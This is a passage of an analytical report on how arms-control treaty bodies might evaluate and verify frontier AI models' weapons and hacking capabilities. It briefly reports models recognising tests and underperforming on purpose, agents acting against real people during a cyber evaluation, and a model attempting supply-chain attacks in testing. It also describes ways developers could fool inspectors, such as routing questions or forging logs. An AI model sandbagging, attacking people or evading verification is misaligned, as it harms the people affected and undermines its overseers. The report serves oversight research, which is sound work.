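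The vendor list could lead towards testing. The group wants it to emphasize platforms that anyone can use without proving who they are, and says it could inform "future technical assessments or exercises" on AI-enabled chemical design. The group does not say who would carry these out. The list of warning signs is further from an evaluation because it covers what users do rather than what a model can do. Its examples include unusual patterns of queries, anonymous access to software for sensitive requests, and rapid work on new precursors without an obvious commercial reason. Most of this activity is visible only to the company running the platform, so the list will help national authorities only if companies look for the signs and report them.

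The group's recommendation on automated laboratories is its clearest call for the OPCW to evaluate the dangers of someone else's technology. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment at the provider's site. The research organisation RAND has identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last. Automated laboratories could weaken some traditional warning signs, because customers do not need to buy chemicals or equipment. In September 2025 the subgroup on synthesis still thought that making and handling toxic chemicals took considerable human expertise, which limited the immediate risk. The group nevertheless wants the OPCW to build "internal capability to evaluate" these laboratories through technical assessments and exercises.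 Inspectors already know how to examine physical sites that contain chemicals, as these laboratories do.

Recommendation 9 asks the OPCW to "evaluate" AI models, but only those that help to identify a substance from instrument readings. Under Recommendation 14, OPCW staff would look for gaps in the treaty's schedules by asking AI tools for new ways of making known warfare agents, especially from uncontrolled chemicals. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would ask much the same thing. The staff would also find out how good the answers were, so if they used a frontier model, they would in effect be evaluating it.

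In September 2025 the group's subgroup on prediction and detection discussed a long-term aim of working with developers of generative AI to monitor for misuse, such as the generation of scheduled chemicals, in line with the work of AI safety institutes. The final recommendations reduced this to partnerships that would make developers more aware of the convention.

### Workshops since the report

Outside the group, the OPCW's work on AI has mostly been teaching and research support. In September 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported launching a pilot project to train people to use AI for chemical safety and security. The non-governmental AiXist Consortium (2025) lists an OPCW research challenge that funded four teams to explore AI for verification and detection.

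The emphasis stayed much the same after the report came out. In June 2026, the OPCW devoted its annual Seoul workshop on peaceful uses of chemistry to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026). Another workshop followed in Hangzhou, China, around the beginning of September, under the theme "Trustworthy AI for responsible use". Nearly 50 participants from 31 countries took part in lectures, tabletop exercises and site visits, according to EHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). Events like these matter for the many national authorities that have no AI specialists, but they do little to teach OPCW staff how to test a frontier model.

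### AI in the inspectors' own work

The IAEA's safeguards department uses AI every day. Paul Schneeweiss of the agency described its projects to the OPCW's group in September 2025. One tool extracts data from states' reports, some of which arrive on paper, and people check the result. Others transcribe, translate and sort open-source information. Staff have a chatbot called ChatSG, which runs on the agency's own computers inside a secured network. The department was also developing prototypes that look for changes to buildings in satellite images and flag relevant events in surveillance footage. In January 2025 it held a workshop on AI in nuclear verification with more than 300 staff and 30 outside experts. Schneeweiss said AI was better suited to making easy tasks more efficient than to going beyond what people can do.

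The agency has also published a guide to deploying AI in the nuclear power industry. This comes closer to assessing AI, but it focuses on whether a tool is fit for use in a power station.

Using AI responsibly does involve testing it. Drawing on the IAEA's experience, the OPCW group advises comparing a tool's output with reference data whose correct answers are known, and setting an error rate that triggers a review. Doing this well teaches some of the skills an evaluator needs. But when the IAEA tests its report reader, the task is fixed, the users want correct results, and the main concern is how often the tool is wrong. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to assume a hostile and persistent user, for whom one success may outweigh many failures.

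The CTBTO has used AI methods in its own field for years. Nimar Arora, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and colleagues developed NET-VISA for the CTBTO's data centre. The program works out which seismic events would best explain the signals from the whole network, and it helps analysts find events that older software missed. This work takes statistical skill, but it has little to do with questioning a language model about weapons.

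The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has four people, who could not evaluate models on top of their present work even if they were experts in AI. The convention's proposed mechanism for scientific advice does not exist yet.

### Pay, computers and money

AI companies compete for the people who can evaluate frontier models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that an IAEA or OPCW inspector earns $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine-learning engineer working on frontier AI earns $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control has mostly recruited from fields with few private-sector alternatives, so the treaty bodies have little experience competing with private employers for staff.

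The comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty. A treaty body would not need people who can build a frontier model, and government institutes already hire capable testers for much less than the companies pay. As a rough estimate, twenty specialists at $130,000 each would cost $2.6 million a year in salaries, or about 3% of the OPCW's budget. At $500,000 each, they would cost $10 million, or 11%. The OPCW could find $2.6 million if its members cared enough, but it would struggle to justify $500,000 salaries to an inspectorate of about 100 people who earn a quarter as much.

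The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already causes a brain drain. The limit is wasteful for chemical inspectors, because their procedures change slowly and their experience stays useful. It would probably do less damage among AI specialists, because few would stay that long anyway and much of what they knew on arrival would be out of date long before then.

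The staff the working group proposes would fall far short of an evaluation team. It wants the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, and to give five to ten of its existing experts advanced training in overseeing AI. The first few data scientists would have more urgent work than testing companies' AI models. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that submit declarations use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten, and staff have to enter the data manually. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages, and much of the older archive is still on paper.

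The OPCW's computers are also set up for purposes other than testing AI models. To protect the information states give it, the OPCW works on an air-gapped system, cut off from the internet and other outside networks. Commercial frontier models normally run on the developer's machines and testers reach them over the internet, so testers could not use the OPCW's system to evaluate them. They could run models with public weights inside the air gap, but the larger ones need expensive chips. The group recommends secure computing on the premises or in a private cloud, intended for a chatbot and a system for reading declarations. An evaluation unit would need a separate set-up and rules about which questions its staff could type into it.

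The treaty bodies would have to pay for all this out of small budgets. The IAEA's regular budget, at more than €400 million, is larger than those of the OPCW and the CTBTO. Well over a third of it goes to verification, but that money already has to cover inspections all over the world. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025 for testing and studying AI, almost as much as 193 states spend on the whole of the OPCW.

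*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, or about €21 million, largely because of unpaid American contributions. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. When member states met in The Hague in November, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told them that the organisation was in a "precarious situation". It may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The OPCW exists to do this work, and if it cannot pay for it, it seems unlikely to fund a new AI unit for now.

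Voluntary contributions could fund such a unit, as the European Union and the United States funded the working group. But a unit that depended on donations would have to please its donors. The United States is also home to many of the companies whose models the unit would test, so the unit could lose both access and money if it reported an unwelcome result.

### What weapons inspectors know

However, the treaty bodies have weapons expertise that most AI testers lack. A tester without that background can see that a model has written a fluent ten-step recipe, but it takes a chemist with the right experience to see that the sixth step will fail or that the recipe omits a precaution the maker needs to survive. The OPCW group says that illicit production has been limited in the past by the need for ingredients, equipment and the skill gained from troubleshooting reactions and scaling them up.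 Test questions about those obstacles reveal much more about uplift than questions with answers in a textbook. OPCW inspectors are well placed to supply such questions because they know how production plants work and train with real warfare agents.

This knowledge has gaps. Very little information is public about the Novichok agents and the other substances that states added to the schedules in 2020. The working group says that the lack of data makes it harder for the OPCW to choose protective and detection equipment. The OPCW would also struggle to mark a model's answers about these substances with much confidence. Governments with weapons laboratories may know more, and some already help AI companies. Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, to find out what its models reveal about nuclear weapons.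 The treaty bodies' expertise would therefore add less for the US government than for the many governments without such laboratories.

They also have practice handling the secrets of governments that distrust one another. The convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW has a detailed policy to accompany it. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA sealed the bomb drawings before American officials took them out of the country. Private AI testers have nothing comparable. But an international staff is also a risk. A marking scheme for questions about nerve agents would be close to a set of instructions, and some governments would not want staff from 30 countries to read it. The problem is worse with bomb designs, because most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and their nationals are not supposed to see such material.

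Treaty bodies could make a useful contribution before they have engineers or chips. A national evaluator could run the model, remove its name from the answers and mix them with answers written by people. OPCW chemists would then mark them without knowing which were which, and note the errors that would stop a real attempt. This would take a few chemists a few weeks. The evaluator would still have to draw out the model's best performance, because the chemists could judge only the answers they received. IAEA staff could do the same for questions about enriching uranium or separating plutonium, because they know these industrial processes well and would not need bomb designs to mark the answers.

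The treaty bodies are better placed than anyone to test whether AI can help a state deceive inspectors. The OPCW's working group warns that someone could use AI to produce misleading data or to design "adversarial molecules", toxic compounds that an AI detection system would mistake for harmless ones. AI companies have little reason to test for this, and they lack the inspectors' instruments and records. The working group wants the OPCW to rely on AI for detection, but the OPCW will first need to know whether AI can be used to deceive it in these ways.

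## How a dangerous capability could be measured

OPCW chemists could grade a model's answers about nerve agents, but the grades would have no consequences under a treaty unless governments had already agreed which result counts as dangerous. AI companies have written such definitions for their own use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, which describes a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that calls for stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. For weapons of mass destruction, that level is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background obtain and use them. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) gives Amazon's threshold as expert-level, interactive instruction that provides "material uplift" over public tools and lets a non-expert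 "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Governments could agree to either definition and still disagree about what "significantly", "material" and "reliably" mean.

Researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights have tried to give these terms measurable definitions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines a non-expert in chemistry as someone who has passed at least one college course in the subject but has not finished a degree in it. The attack must be intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Uplift is material if people with the model do better than people with a search engine, and the difference is both statistically significant and at least 10% of the marking scale.

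A treaty could adopt all of this. A model would then have a dangerous chemical capability if people with one chemistry course and no degree planned a mass-casualty attack better with it than with a search engine. Experts who did not know who had used the model would score the plans, and the difference would have to be at least 10 points out of 100. Each number is a judgement, like the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, but is based on much less physics.

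A dangerous capability requires more than knowledge. A model may know which chemicals form a nerve agent but be unable to adapt a plan when an ingredient is missing. Willingness to answer is separate from both. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), all the frontier models tested beat human experts on a test of knowledge related to chemical weapons. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 3.3% of explicitly harmful chemical questions, while Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, refused 92.7%.

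Developers can change how often a model refuses requests without reducing its ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also much better at hacking. An inspector who tested only the public versions could therefore conclude that Astra was less dangerous, which is why evaluators try to test with the safeguards switched off. Even those tests measure only ability, which is one part of the real-world risk.

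### Question sets

The cheapest method is a written exam. Many developers use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work, such as handling pathogens. A program can mark it in minutes, and another laboratory can repeat it exactly. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used the experts' score on the chemistry questions as its warning line. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, in the newsletter osint4cbrne, puts that score at 43.3%. Guessing among four answers would give 25%, so the questions were hard even for experts.

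The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, instead of having it write an answer. The model has no opportunity to refuse, so the score depends on its knowledge rather than its willingness to answer. The report acknowledges that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use chemical weapons.

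Exams are more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. But few frontier models still fail. The UK AI Security Institute finds that models now outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

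### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, a specialist plays the attacker, questions the model at length and judges whether its help would work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) red-teamed three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for guidance on recovering live poliovirus from commercially available synthetic DNA, judged the answers accurate, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

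Brent and McKelvey also dispute the common reassurance that making a virus takes tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to write down. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that a model can put more of the knowledge needed for such a project into words than people who design safety tests assume.

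However, these were dialogues, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. There was also no comparison group with a search engine. Experts know which question to ask next and can spot a wrong answer, while novices often can't do either. Red-teaming can show that a model is able to produce dangerous help, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do so or for whom. Gupta and colleagues similarly call it valuable for "existence proofs" but an unstable basis for measuring uplift. For a treaty body, the result would also depend on which experts it hires.

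### Long agent tasks

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. Hacking is well suited to testing agents because a practice network runs the same software as a real one, so the evaluator can watch the whole attack. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, much of the work happens at a laboratory bench.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results from "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it and was not penalized for setting off alarms,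 so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also lists reasons for caution: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a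 lot longer".

Some cyber tests are still too hard for frontier models. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

Agent tasks need close supervision. A model may reach the secret string by a shortcut the evaluator did not intend, so the AI Security Institute reviews transcripts by hand to check that cheating has not inflated its published results. The tests can also do harm. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, and it paused its riskiest tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring, according to its *Building a more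 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A treaty body that ran such tests could cause an incident in a member state's networks.

### The argument over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Sceptics suspected that the company was exaggerating. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and had not caused a catastrophe.

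*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of the ability to exploit known flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also found two reasons why comparisons with GPT-5.5 disagreed. Some had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

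The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

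Epoch AI needed two months and a large collection of scores to settle half of the question, even though it had no stake in the answer. Governments would be under more pressure to disagree if they had to impose a duty based on such evidence. A treaty would at least have to name the exact model version being tested and assess finding flaws separately from exploiting them.

### Trials with human participants

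The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, withhold it from others and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One randomly assigned group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, both groups used harmless materials in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether participants finished the three core tasks.

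Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with growing cells: 68.8% of people succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

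This result does not rule out a dangerous capability, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. The models also date from the summer of 2025.

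Trials at a desk are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested biology novices on written questions and computer tasks. Ten came from outside the sciences, and 47 had scientific training and some programming experience. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, 527 participants planned imaginary attacks. One group used an unreleased frontier model, another used a search engine, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts marked each plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had been used. Uplift counted as material only if the model helped with both new plans and revisions.

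| Type of weapon | Plans made with the model | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling of material) | 91 | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical row shows why a treaty shouldn't equate good instruction with uplift. Experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level in more than two-thirds of cases, but the plans as a whole did not improve enough to count as uplift. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the results of a repeat test were below the thresholds.

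Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of delivery are experts' estimates. Amazon was also testing its own model. The recruiters invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and dozens of specialists did the marking. A treaty body could perhaps run one such trial a year, but developers release several frontier models in that time.

### Thinner tests for chemistry

Recent reports on individual models support the complaint that developers test chemistry less thoroughly than biology. Amazon gave Nova 2.0 Lite 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The developers of Beam used knowledge tests, agent tasks, refusals and a trial with human participants for biological weapons, but relied on a multiple-choice exam for chemical weapons. According to osint4cbrne, OpenAI treats the two as one category and uses biological tests as the indicator for both.

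Gupta and colleagues' study is an exception, with 137 participants in chemistry and 139 in biology. There are also plenty of test questions, with more than 30,000 in one recent set, ChemSafetyBench. But osint4cbrne points out that the existing chemical question sets all test whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it.

It made sense for developers to start with biology, because a pathogen can spread by itself and kill far more people than a chemical weapon can. But a model's score on biology tests is a poor guide to its chemical capability. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) explains that poisons such as ricin are easy to produce but hard to deliver, whereas the main difficulty with sarin has been making it, because governments control the ingredients. A model that suggested ways around those controls would worry a chemist even if it were mediocre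 at biology. Capability tests are less extensive in chemistry, which is also the field in which a treaty body has inspectors.

### What repeated failure rules out

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same task 30 times, independently, and it fails every time. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate at the usual 95% confidence level is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n when p is small. A success rate of up to about 10% is therefore still plausible after 30 failures, and up to about 1% after 300.

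Even a 1% success rate can matter to an attacker who keeps trying, because 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Those attempts would cost $5,000 in total at $50 each, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost.

A treaty would have to settle who bears the burden of proof when test results leave doubt. Scholefield and colleagues report that Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If a model failed a task 30 times, Righetti's approach would impose no duty on anyone, but Miotti and Wasil's might require the developer to continue to 300 or more trials, which would still cover only one task.

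The 3/n rule also holds only for the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluator used. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). An evaluator who gave Mythos Preview 10 million tokens could probably have seen it fail 300 times, correctly applied the rule, and reported a success rate of at most 1%. With 100 million tokens, the same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

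Weak elicitation, meaning testing that fails to draw out a model's full ability, is a serious threat to any treaty measure. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of cyber task the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. The institute had earlier found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, and its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau across seven models. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so if a treaty fixed the budget, its tests would underestimate each generation of models by more than the one before.

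More computing doesn't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The institute found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Advice on a chemical synthesis is harder to check from a computer, so extra computing may improve it less than it improves hacking.

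The institute is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more spending does not enable a model to complete harder tasks. A treaty could require evaluators to test models up to that budget and publish the whole curve of results. In July 2026 a ten-member network of national evaluators, which includes Britain, the United States, the European Union and Japan but not China, completed guidance on elicitation and on making results comparable, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February the members had not yet settled which measures to prioritise when time and money are short.

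### Models that recognise tests, and models that change

Researchers have found that frontier models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently when they do. If a model deliberately performed below its ability during a test, the 3/n rule would be invalid, because the model could fail 300 attempts as easily as 30 and its failures would reveal nothing about its ability. More realistic tests reduce the problem, as does further training that rewards the model for success, but neither lets a treaty body be sure that a low score reflects the model's full ability.

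A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. In April 2026 Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system. A later version under the same name completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A treaty would need a rule on how much a model may change before it needs retesting, as well as proof that the tested model is the one in use.

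No such rule would work once a developer has published the weights. Anyone can then retrain the model, attach better tools or strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The published version's score is therefore only a minimum for what users may get out of it. Before release, an evaluator can try the retraining that a hostile user might attempt, but can't foresee every method. Open-weight models are also close behind the best. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this Chinese model, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November 2026, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new practice networks. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking.

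That delay is useful to a treaty body because a dangerous result from a closed model would give governments a few months' warning before anyone could download something similar. Once such a model can be downloaded, uplift is harder to define. The Beam report judged the model's contribution to biological weapons immaterial "relative to the open-weight baseline". That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but if a treaty used it, the baseline would rise with each new open model, and a series of small steps could each pass the test while the help available to an attacker kept growing. A fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, would avoid this.

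### How quickly a written test expires

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a fixed test might become outdated. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the tier as saturated. Jogalekar counts 27 months between the first use of a Novichok nerve agent and its listing in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. At that speed, a test that negotiators chose in July 2025 would take effect in October 2027, more than a year after the best model had nearly mastered it.

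A saturated test still shows that a model exceeds the treaty's capability threshold. But before long every frontier model exceeds it, and open-weight models follow. The parties must then either impose the treaty's duties on all of these models or agree on a harder test.

Publishing the questions would make a test obsolete even sooner, because developers could train on them, deliberately or not. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog that relays OpenAI's figures. The newer flaws may have been harder, but they were also less likely to have been in the model's training data. A treaty annex would probably stay useful longer if it specified how to produce new questions but kept the questions secret.

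### A fixed test, a threshold in words or a compute limit

With a fixed test, governments know in advance what will trigger a duty, and inspectors have little room for favouritism, but the test soon goes out of date. A threshold described in words lasts longer because experts can apply it to abilities that the drafters did not foresee. OpenAI already uses thresholds of this kind. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote the threshold, applied it and decided to release the model. Under a treaty, experts from rival governments would have to agree on the wording, how to apply it and what should follow.

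The simplest alternative is to measure training compute instead of abilities. Developers can count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can find. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a former US executive order required reports above 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousand-fold range, which suggests that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

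The right threshold also falls over time, because better methods produce the same ability with less training. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues cite would revise the threshold every couple of months. A limit on training does not cover the computing a model uses while it works, which made a large difference on The Last Ones. A small model with specialised training in chemistry could stay below any likely limit.

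Some definitions of frontier AI do not rely on compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with progress, but the paper acknowledges that it can miss a narrow system with one dangerous skill. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes specialised models and sets no numerical threshold. This covers narrow systems too, but leaves developers unsure whether the rules apply to them.

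The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general definition of a chemical weapon with schedules of particular chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly define the dangerous capability in words and set out the current test in an annex. It could require developers to submit models above a compute threshold, along with any specialised models that experts consider risky. The annex would need frequent changes, and even the chemical convention's quickest procedure gives members 90 days to object to each one.

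## How claims about AI models could be verified

Even if governments agreed on a capability threshold and an excellent test for it, each would have reason to doubt another's announcement that its newest model had scored below the threshold. The tested model might not be the one in use, and a stronger model might be running somewhere else. The IAEA faces the same two problems with uranium and calls them correctness and completeness.

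The RAND study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expands the IAEA's division into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that a developer trained and ran its declared models as it says; that those models have the properties the rules require, such as a low enough score; that known data centres do no undeclared work; and that there are no hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detection on that task.

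The study describes six "layers" of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network cables between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all four tasks. The layers also protect one another. A government that wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers, any of whom might reveal the tampering in an interview or through a whistleblower programme.

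### Identifying a model by its hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, commonly 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single weight in a model's file produces a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a way to make two files with the same hash using the standard functions. A developer can publish the hash without revealing the model, because nobody can work back from the string to the weights.

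Before an evaluation, the developer would send the hash of the model's weights to the treaty body. The evaluator would hash the file it received, check that the two hashes matched and run the test. Months later, an inspector could hash the file on a server that answers customers' requests. If that hash matched too, the file on the server would be the one the evaluator had tested. Free, standard software can compute and compare the hashes.

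Hashes match only if the weights are exactly the same. Developers often compress weights so that a model runs on fewer chips, which changes the hash completely but may barely change the model's abilities. A short round of further training also changes the hash and may change the abilities a great deal. Comparing hashes can't distinguish the two cases, so a developer would have to register each version and show how it was made from the previous one. The instructions and tools around a model also affect its abilities, so the treaty body would need hashes of those too.

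A matching file also doesn't prove the chips are using it. Baker and colleagues describe a developer whose code sends safety-related questions to a safer model and all other questions to a different one. An inspector who compared the hashes and asked a few dangerous questions would find nothing wrong. To catch this, inspectors need evidence of what the chips computed.

### Logging the work and re-running part of it

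During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. For verification, a developer would also keep the code, the data used between one checkpoint and the next, and any random numbers that affected the result. It would hash each item immediately and send the treaty body only the hashes, which are short strings that don't reveal the underlying material. If the developer later substituted a less incriminating checkpoint, its hash would not match the one the treaty body had on file.

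The log for a model in use would contain users' requests, the answers and the hash of the model that produced them. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the log would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a large model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because users' requests can include medical records or state secrets.

To check a training log, an inspector picks a stretch of it at random. The developer delivers the starting checkpoint, the data and the code to a computer that both sides have examined. The computer hashes them to confirm that they match the log, reruns that stretch of training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. If the weights agree, that stretch of training very probably happened as recorded. For a model in use, the computer reruns individual requests. The inspector only needs to learn whether the results agree.

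Re-running an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same result, even when the operator is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them up, and that order can vary. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the work into blocks, re-running some of them in protected hardware and accepting small differences. But a dishonest operator could hide messages in differences that look like rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier doesn't have to accept any differences when checking models in use. Its method predicted their exact outputs on four types of Nvidia chip without special routines to force a fixed order of calculation, though the verifier must know the settings that affect the result.

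A developer could also forge a log that passes the check. It could join records of different training runs together, so that only a few transitions are false. Or it could write code that appears to train the model but copies finished weights hidden in the data. Inspectors could respond by requiring the developer to use a random data order and by testing each checkpoint for memorisation of the most recent training data, which normally occurs during training. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have tested these defences and that someone may invent a forgery that defeats them.

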